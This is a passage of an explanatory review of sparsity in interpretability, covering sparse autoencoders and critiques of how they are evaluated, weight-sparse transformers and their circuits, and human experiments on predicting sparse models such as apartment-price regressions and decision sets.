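Sparsity tied attention more closely to the internal representations but less closely to the words. Each internal representation mixes information from many words, so attention to only three positions doesn't single out three words. On the other two data sets, the correlation with words again fell for the transformer but rose for the recurrent network, in one case from 0.25 to 0.45. A program computed all of these numbers, and the influence measure is only an approximation. An earlier study using a different measure found that sparse attention helped.

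### One unit, several meanings

Single neurons often show the same mixing, responding to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis (Elhage et al., 2022), is that a network represents more things than it has units by giving each thing its own direction in the space of activations.

Suppose a layer with only two units represents three topics by directions 120 degrees apart:

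medicine = (1, 0), music = (−0.5, 0.87), sport = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit goes up for medicine and down for both music and sport, so no single word describes it. Activations of (1, 0) could mean that the text is about medicine. Because the three directions add up to zero, (1, 0) also equals 2 × medicine + 1 × music + 1 × sport. Both descriptions fit the activations perfectly, just as both tables of loadings fit the questionnaire. If most texts are about a single topic, the sparser description is the right one.

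### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network nobody knows the directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find them:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activations x for every token.
2. Compute a longer list of numbers z = f(Wₑx + bₑ), where Wₑ is a matrix of encoder weights, bₑ is a list of constants, and f replaces negative numbers by zero. Each entry zⱼ is the activation of one learned feature.
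3. Reconstruct the original activations as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b, where dⱼ is the direction belonging to feature j and b is another list of constants. The directions together form the decoder, or dictionary.
4. Adjust the encoder and the decoder to minimise the loss, averaged over all tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

5. Collect the texts on which each feature is most active, and have a person or another language model describe what they have in common.

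The penalty is the lasso's, but it applies to the activations z. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders trained for Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 learned features, of which typically about 160 were active on any one token. The weights are not sparse, and the encoder and the decoder each have about 170 million of them. Even the sparse part is much longer than the models in the earlier sections, since accounting for one token would require going through about 160 features.

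In factor analysis terms, the learned features are factors, their directions are columns of loadings, and their activations are factor scores. Sparse autoencoders thus rely on sparse scores, as Rohe and Zeng did when they used streaks in the scores to locate the axes. However, their theorem does not cover sparse autoencoders, because Rohe and Zeng had far fewer factors than variables, while a sparse autoencoder has many times more features than the layer has units.

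### Known features in artificial data

Early sparse autoencoders found features for DNA sequences and legal terms in small networks, and later teams trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Researchers usually reasoned that an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well from a few features must have found the features the network uses. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up a random selection of them, 20 on average, each scaled by a random positive amount.

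They trained four autoencoder designs on these data and gave each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for every data point, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka arranges its features in a hierarchy. A true feature counts as recovered if some learned direction has a high cosine similarity to it, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

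When all the true features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a learned counterpart with a similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

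In a second, more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 data point in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The feature frequencies largely account for the gap between variance explained and features recovered. The most common 8% of the features produce about 55% of all the activations, so an autoencoder can greatly reduce its error by learning those and approximating the rest.

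These features appeared independently of one another, which is unlikely in a language model. TopK again did best on another artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 100 active features, the average similarity between its learned features and the true ones was 0.83, compared with 0.38 to 0.50 for the other designs, although every design explained at least 84% of the variance.

### Partly random baselines

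Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues took an indirect approach. They crippled the autoencoders on purpose and checked whether the standard scores dropped. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, which largely determine the texts on which each feature is active. The decoder and the activation thresholds still learn.
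- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions that may move a little. After every training step, the program pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8.

The third baseline came from an observation during ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, most of one autoencoder's directions were still close to their random starting points, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

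To measure interpretability, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini, a language model, up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and had it write a short description of the feature. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini received the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature, and had to pick out those that did. The score is the share of texts it classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. Over 200 features, a partly random baseline averaged 0.87 and the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. The only human check was a brief look at the texts behind some of the best-scoring features.

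Two further tests check whether the features are useful. In the probing test, a program picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and trains a classifier on it. In the editing test, it replaces some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the language model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active features in the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

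| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that baselines match trained autoencoders, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. It would be fairer to say that the baselines come close. The two baseline scores come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines did well on everything. Across two language models, the trained autoencoders were also significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

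The interpretability result is also less surprising than it sounds. The score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen baseline has a fully trained encoder. When the encoder was frozen, which is a stricter control, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The soft-frozen directions also aren't very random. A random direction starts nearly perpendicular to any given true feature, but training can turn it until its similarity to that feature is about 0.6 without exceeding the 0.8 limit.

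Tightening the limit to 0.95 helps answer this last objection, because a direction can then reach a similarity of only about 0.3. The variance explained fell to 0.69, but probing accuracy was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so a good probing result is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own representation of the concept.

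A high score therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary is the right one, and the useful measure is how far the score exceeds those of the baselines. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict against the method.

### Features that fail to respond

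Even if a feature's description fits the texts that activate it, the feature may stay inactive on other texts that fit equally well. The automated score rarely reveals this because the inactive texts in its test are chosen at random, and few of them come close to fitting the description. This matters to someone who wants to use a "harmful requests" feature as an alarm, because the alarm may miss some harmful requests.

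Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write 10 similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They tested 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma-2-2B. Most had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were activated by half or fewer of the new texts and 23 by a fifth or fewer. In a blinded check, people (including at least one of the researchers) rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, so poor texts do not explain the failures.

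About 6% of the well-scored features had poor sensitivity. The true share could differ, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that depend on a long context, which together made up 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries.

Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. At a given dictionary size, it was also lower when fewer features were active at once, so more sparsity made the features less reliable. One known cause is feature absorption. If a dictionary has features for both "mathematics" and "algebra", the sparsity penalty favours using only the "algebra" feature on a text about algebra. The "mathematics" feature then stays inactive on that text, even though its name suggests it would be active.

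### Hidden meanings and duplicates

A test can also miss a feature's second meaning. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Both are rare, so a random sample of texts may contain neither. The description "Socrates" would then get a perfect score, because it correctly predicts that the feature is inactive on every text in the sample.

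Their own test gives a language model a description of a feature and three texts on which the feature has low, medium and high activation. The model has to rank the texts by activation, and random guessing would succeed one time in six. They also object to weighting all features equally in the average, because a few contribute much more to the reconstruction than others. In the median autoencoder, which has thousands of features, the ten most frequent account for 7.8% of the total activation on a typical input.

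Zhang and Wang applied the test to more than 600 autoencoders. The language model ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most, and 64.1% for the rest. This gap was small, and not significant for two of the seven designs. It was wider in BatchTopK autoencoders, with 61.5% for the top quarter and 69.9% for the bottom quarter. Because a language model did the judging, Zhang and Wang also checked 210 autoencoders trained on artificial data with known concepts. The features that contributed most were again less likely to respond to only one concept.

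The same features were also more often near-duplicates. In the median autoencoder, they had 1.64 times as many close neighbours in the dictionary as the average feature. In one dictionary, a feature for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" had similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.74) and were almost never active together. Zhang and Wang found that adding either direction to the language model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output, although a reader would take the two features for separate concepts. This duplication does not increase the sparsity penalty, because only one of the two features is active at a time.

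### Do the scores predict usefulness?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with higher interpretability scores are better for steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the language model writes. Steering with a "cake" feature, for example, should make the model write about cake. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model scored the interpretability of each autoencoder's features. A language model also rated the steered texts from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

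The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, so if we pick two of the autoencoders at random, the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active features. Among those with about 520 active features, it was −0.22, which could be due to chance.

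Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the language model's confidence in its next word. Selection roughly doubled the steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. The percentage gain from selection was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (−0.07). Wang and colleagues took this to suggest that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective features, but the percentage gain also depends on how badly an autoencoder steered before selection, so it doesn't measure how well the selected features steer. The first correlation is better evidence, and it supports using the interpretability score only as a rough guide.

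### Networks with mostly zero weights

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations but leaves the network as tangled as before. Another approach is to train a network whose own weights are sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited the activations to about 1 nonzero value in 4.

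They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the part of the network that does a task, they proceeded as follows:

1. Divide the network into nodes, such as single neurons and single channels of an attention layer. Every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.
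2. Give every node a switch. When the switch is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training data.
3. Train the switches to keep the error on the task low with as few nodes as possible, until they give the smallest circuit that reaches a set error.
4. Count the edges that remain, and average over the tasks.

At the same overall prediction loss, the sparse networks' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense networks. When Gao and colleagues switched off only the nodes in a task's circuit, the network became much worse at that task.

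A program produced the 16-fold figure, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They therefore also studied by hand three circuits that they had chosen for looking simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the network produces the matching mark. Each step can be described plainly, and the rest of the network is unnecessary for the task.

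Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the network wrongly close a nested list with a single bracket. The full network made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense networks of similar ability. This is much stronger evidence of understanding than an automated score, because people used the explanation to predict an error they had not yet seen. However, they were specialists who had built the network.

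Even these circuits are simple only in relation to their tasks. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that its four main components have. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing its task. They could only partly interpret a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. They also caution that fixing a node at its average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the network.

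Making a network of fixed size sparser makes its predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights predicts better and has smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so the method is unlikely ever to produce a leading language model.

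To get around this, they trained a sparse network together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense network. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

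### Explaining single weights

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may have other functions elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a single short rule that describes when a weight matters across all the training text. They set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the network's predictions changed most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read these passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs.

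To score a rule, they compared prediction losses. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact network and L₋ the loss with the weight switched off everywhere. Let L₁ be the loss with the weight switched on only where the rule applies, and L₂ the loss with it switched on only where the rule does not apply. The two criteria are

recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₋ − L₀)

When a rule is good, nearly all of the weight's effect occurs where the rule applies, so the recovery is near 1 and the inverse is near 0. One weight in the Python network of Gao and colleagues has the rule "the current word is *import* or *from*", with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A weight passes if its best rule applies to no more than half of all positions and has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25.

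The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight had to pass on average over ten new text samples, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

| Network | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
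| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story networks are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. By the strictest test, the sparse one had about six times as many explainable weights, but about 90% of its nonzero weights failed. The abstract's figure of 12 to 31% is higher than the last column supports. Weights with a large effect on the predictions passed more often, and about a quarter of those in the sparse networks did.

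Gemini wrote the rules, and whether they passed depended on the measured losses, not on the judgment of a person or a language model. The choice of language model still matters, because pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points among the four that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried, although the order of the networks stayed the same. Some failures may also reflect the form of the rules, which mostly test one word or its immediate neighbours and can't easily express a condition like "inside an open quotation".

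Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of weights in a sparse network have an explanation. This would be true of any network in which 99% of the weights are zero, even if nobody could explain any of the others.

A rule that passes also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. One neuron in the Python network seems to detect numbers, and it has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for these weights separately cover one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers and a few other cases. They are more precise than the label "detects numbers", but a reader has to remember nine of them for a single neuron.

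## Whether people can predict what a sparse model will do

Programs and language models produced most of the interpretability scores for neural networks, but researchers have more often used people to test smaller models. The usual test is forward simulation, in which a person works out a model's output from the model and an input. For example, the clinic's two-variable formula is 128 + 5.1 × age + 3.9 × body mass index. For a patient one standard deviation above average in both, the right answer is 137.0, whatever her actual blood pressure, and a physician who says 140 has a simulation error of 3.0. Forward simulation tests only one of the four meanings of "interpretable", which is whether a reader can predict the output.

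Participants usually practise before the test. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for example, people look at a curve with a highlighted stretch and predict which of two classes an AI will assign the curve to. They learn the AI's answer after each practice trial but not during the test. Because a good score can come partly from remembering the practice examples, a fair experiment needs a comparison group that gets the same practice without seeing how the model works.

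### Two variables or eight, visible or hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) included such groups. Its four experiments involved 3,800 people in total, all laypeople in the United States who did the task for pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used a linear regression to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side.

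In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split at random into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight inputs for each apartment, including the maintenance fee and distance from the subway.

The two models made the same predictions for nearly all of the apartments. To arrange this, the researchers gave the eight-variable model the same intercept and coefficients for bathrooms and floor area as the two-variable model, then fitted the other six coefficients. They picked apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the groups must therefore come from how the model looked. People with the eight-variable model could have ignored the six extra terms and still arrived at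 the same rounded prices, but they had no way of knowing this.

Each participant with a model went through these steps:

1. Practise on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and then the real price.
2. For each of twelve new apartments, guess what the model will predict.
3. See the model's actual prediction and rate one's confidence in it.
4. Give one's own estimate of the price.

The second step is the forward simulation. On the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve, the groups ranked as follows:

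| | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables | Smallest simulation error | In between |
| Eight variables | Largest simulation error | In between |

The gap between the best and worst groups was $129,000, about a tenth of the average price of $1.2 million. So sparsity made a large difference when people could see the coefficients. But seeing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them. People who saw eight predicted the model's output less accurately than people who saw none and had only the practice examples to go by.

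Someone who tries to add up eight products mentally can easily end up further from the model's prediction than someone who thinks of a similar apartment. The coefficient for the number of rooms was also negative, so more rooms lowered the predicted price. This is normal when the model also counts bedrooms and bathrooms, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that it confused people. They had not planned the analysis that singled out the visible eight-variable model, but it gave the same result in their second experiment.

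### Following the model and catching its mistakes

On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-variable model kept their estimates no closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-variable model did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected that people who could predict the model would trust it more and follow it more closely where it was reliable. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-variable model did report more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. All four groups with a model estimated prices better than the group without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model.

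The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom and priced it at $1.5 million, so anyone who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a much lower price. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't, and those who saw the two-variable model's coefficients estimated $1.48 million on average. The number of variables had no strong effect, so the harm came from showing people the coefficients rather than from sparsity.

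Three more experiments followed, each with new participants.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did visible coefficients make the error harder to catch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the people saw a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

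The third experiment also used a better measure of how far people follow a model, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. This measure separates people who moved towards the model from people who already agreed with it. Again, the weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-variable model and the hidden eight-variable one. Another group saw the same predictions labelled "Human Expert" and followed them no more closely.

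Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why the harm from visible coefficients disappeared in the third experiment. The coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment itself, which would matter less once they had already studied each apartment for their first estimate. Alternatively, people may have anchored their own estimates on the price they had just guessed the model would predict. Those who saw the two-variable model's coefficients guessed its inflated price correctly, so their anchor would have been too high. Those who didn't see the coefficients often relied on common sense about apartments and wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout. Their guesses were therefore less accurate as predictions of the model, but the lower anchor may have helped them correct its error.

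The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, so nobody could anchor on a guess. It used only the two-variable model, with visible or hidden coefficients, and two odd apartments, one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants were told in red text that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and were asked to take this into account. Without this message, people with visible coefficients again corrected the model less than people with hidden ones. Both groups corrected it more when they saw the message, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

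This shows that the effect doesn't require anchoring on a guess, and it fits the idea that people overlooked the layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload, but two coefficients are not much information, and the researchers did not record what people looked at or thought about. Perhaps a visible formula makes a price look justified. The message can't rule this out, because it told people to use the layout as well as drawing their attention to it. Either way, sparsity did not prevent the effect, since nobody in this experiment saw more than two coefficients.

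The practical suggestions are easy to implement. A hospital could flag patients with rare combinations of values, or ask physicians for their own estimate before showing the model's. It could also hide the coefficients by default and let physicians open them with one click.

A later experiment offers mild evidence in the other direction. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants forecast bicycle demand. Those with a transparent model, which came with plots of each variable's effect, had lower average errors than those with a hidden one, whether or not they could adjust the model's forecasts. The paper reports this only as a descriptive trend. Being allowed to adjust the forecasts had a clearer effect. The average error was 128 for people who couldn't change the forecasts, 110 for those who could change them by up to 50, and 100 for those who could use them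 freely. These results don't directly contradict the apartment experiments, because a model can help on average and still make a rare mistake harder to notice.

### What slows readers down

Counting variables is only one way to measure a model's complexity. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, compared several kinds of complexity in decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. They invented a computer system that recommends meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. One rule might be that if the weather is sunny and the alien is calm, the alien wants vegetables or grains. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to imitate the output of a learning algorithm.

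They recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk but analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. Participants did three tasks: they predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and said whether changing one fact would change the recommendation. The table shows how much longer a correct answer took, averaged over the three tasks.

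| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in the outcome of each line | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Defining the concepts separately instead of spelling them out in each line | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

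The effect of repetition could be due to chance, and the effect of length was clearly significant in only one of the two settings. New concepts slowed readers by far the most. For example, a clinic's rules might define "frail" as "over 75 and underweight, or recently hospitalised" and then use the word in several lines. Readers were faster when the condition was written out each time, even though the lines were longer and a programmer would consider the definition tidier. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest a separate definition may make the rules harder to scan.

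Measures that count entries don't capture this effect. Packing the six-variable blood pressure model into the single term z, as in the first section, cut the L0 count from 6 to 1 but gave the reader a new concept to learn. Factors and learned features in neural networks also shorten the list by adding concepts. Familiar concepts may be less of a burden, since a physician doesn't need to look up "hypertension", but the alien experiments deliberately excluded them and so can't show how much less.

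None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took more time over hard rules instead of making more mistakes. They might not have had that extra time in a busy emergency room. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024), which tested simulated readers and then real ones, similarly found that the value of a sparse explanation depended on how much mental effort the reader could put in. It also found that forward simulation required faithful explanations, meaning ones that match what the model does.

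Explanations that are easier to read can be less faithful to the model. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) compared sparse linear models with models that draw a separate curve for each variable. The sparse models took the least effort to read but were the least accurate, while the curves were the most accurate but took the most effort. Their method smooths out some of the bends in the curves, which reduces the effort and keeps most of the accuracy. The two user studies involved 400 Mechanical Turk workers, according to *Human-centred explainable AI*, an article from NUS Computing at the researchers' university.

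### Three weights or six

The most recent of these experiments did not show the advantage of sparsity seen in the apartment experiments. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained small neural networks to classify wines as good or bad and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six input variables, and then explained each network with a simpler model. Some participants saw a list of weights, of which either three or all six were nonzero. Others saw a decision tree two or three levels deep, and a third group saw weights on some trials and a tree on others. The 340 participants were members of the public recruited through the website Prolific, not counting another 300 who had failed a simple comprehension test.

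Each participant predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory. They were not significantly better at predicting it from three weights than from six.

Several things could explain the difference. The step from three weights to six is smaller than the step from two to eight. Participants also chose between two answers instead of estimating a price, so they only needed to know whether the sum was above or below a threshold. The groups were much smaller too, with about 28 people for each combination of data, explanation and complexity, compared with about 250 per group in the first apartment experiment, so a modest benefit from sparsity could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that removing a weight always makes a model easier to predict.

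The type of explanation mattered more than its length, but neither type was always better:

- For mushrooms, with the explanation on screen, people were right 78.7% of the time with a tree and 65.6% with weights.
- For wine, when they had to rely on memory, they were right 63.9% of the time after learning from a tree and 72.3% after learning from weights.

Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data were less linear, which suits a tree, and that people found trees harder to remember than weights. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and following the explanation exactly would have been right 90% of the time, because the researchers chose cases in which the explanation agreed with the network at that rate. On the mushroom data, people who could see the weights achieved less than half of the possible gain over guessing.

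Part of the loss probably came from arithmetic. In a preliminary study, 24 university students thought aloud while they worked. Some made rough calculations with the weights, and others judged which way the variables pushed the answer, without adding anything up. Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of these strategies and fitted it to the answers of the 340 participants. For wine, where the numbers were large, simulated readers who calculated were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who didn't. For mushrooms, where the numbers were small, calculating worked better (62.7% against 52.8%). These results come from simulated readers, but they support the first section's point that small whole numbers make a scoring sheet easier to use.

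### Two weights that specialists misread

All the linear models so far add up their terms and stop. Many medical and financial models go one step further because they predict a probability. Logistic regression, the standard method, computes a sum s and then bends it into a number between 0 and 1:

s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Because of the second step, the same weight affects different people's predicted risks differently. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob, whose predicted risks are 0.10 and 0.25. If a variable with a weight of 1.61 goes up by one unit, logistic regression multiplies each person's odds, p / (1 − p), by e¹·⁶¹, or about 5. Alice's odds rise from 0.111 to 0.556, so her risk becomes 0.556 / 1.556 = 0.357. Bob's odds rise from 0.333 to 1.667, so his risk becomes 0.625.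 If the threshold for high risk is 0.5, Bob crosses it and Alice doesn't.

To test whether people can do this, Dervovic and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their firm, and analysed the answers of 36. No other experiment described here used specialists. Each participant saw six pairs of models with only two input variables. One model in each pair was a logistic regression. The other was a linear approximation to it, in which a one-unit change in a variable always changes the risk by the same amount, except that the risk can't go below 0 or above 1. For Alice and Bob, that amount would be 0.31. Participants saw the weights, an input and the resulting risk, and then said whether changing one variable would raise or lower the risk, and by roughly how much.

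Participants predicted the direction of a change well, since the sign of the weight gives the answer, and the linear models had an advantage of only 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the size of the change, the advantage was 23 to 50 points. Most answers about size were right for the linear models, but only a few were right for the logistic models, where the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers. Even so, most participants said neither kind of model was easier to use.

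The experiment was harder than ordinary professional practice in that nobody told the participants that one of the models was a logistic regression, so they couldn't look up the formula or apply what they knew about odds. They had to work out each model's behaviour from three training examples. The result is therefore better evidence about publishing bare weights than about what a statistician can do with a familiar model. But a patient or a loan applicant would probably get only bare weights, and these models were already about as sparse as a useful model can be, so removing more variables would not have helped. A scoring sheet avoids most of the difficulty if it prints the risk next to each total, because then the reader only has to add.

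### A sparse last layer

Linear models also appear at the end of large neural networks. Many image classifiers compute a long list of learned features, then use a weighted sum of them to decide what the picture shows. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this last layer with a sparse one fitted with the elastic net. For a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the new layer needed only 20 to 30 of the 2,048 learned features for each class. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

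They tested the result on Mechanical Turk workers with no training in the task. Each worker saw pictures illustrating five randomly chosen features that the last layer used for some class, along with their weights, but wasn't told the class. The worker then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The answer counted as correct if the network also gave that photograph the highest probability of belonging to the class.

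| Last layer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 63.0% |
| Dense | 35.6% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Workers did equally well with the sparse layer when the right photograph did not belong to the class, so they were predicting the network's output and not just recognising objects. Helping people predict the network is the clearest benefit of sparsity in these experiments.

The design favours the sparse layer, though. Five features are about a fifth of those the sparse layer uses for a class, but only about 0.2% of those the dense layer uses. The dense layer might have been easier to predict from fifty features. The comparison is still fair for a reader who has time for only five, and a second result supports it. When Wong and colleagues let each layer use only its ten largest weights per class, the dense layer's accuracy dropped from 74.0% to 58.5%, while the sparse layer's dropped only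 from 72.2% to 69.8%, so a few weights represent the sparse layer much better than the dense one.

The researchers also used sparse layers to make predictions of their own. They examined a language model that detects toxic comments. Its developers had retrained it because an earlier version treated the names of religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity. In the retrained model's sparse layer, these names counted as evidence against toxicity, so the researchers expected that adding one to an insult would make the model classify the insult as harmless. Appending "christianity" to toxic sentences did lower their scores, from just above the threshold of 0.5 to between 0.45 and 0.49. This is the same kind of evidence as the correct prediction about the bracket-counting circuit in the previous section.

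### What a correct prediction leaves open

People who can predict what a model will do may still be unable to tell whether it is accurate. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 novices on Mechanical Turk explanations of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York, and asked them to choose the more accurate one. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was the right choice.

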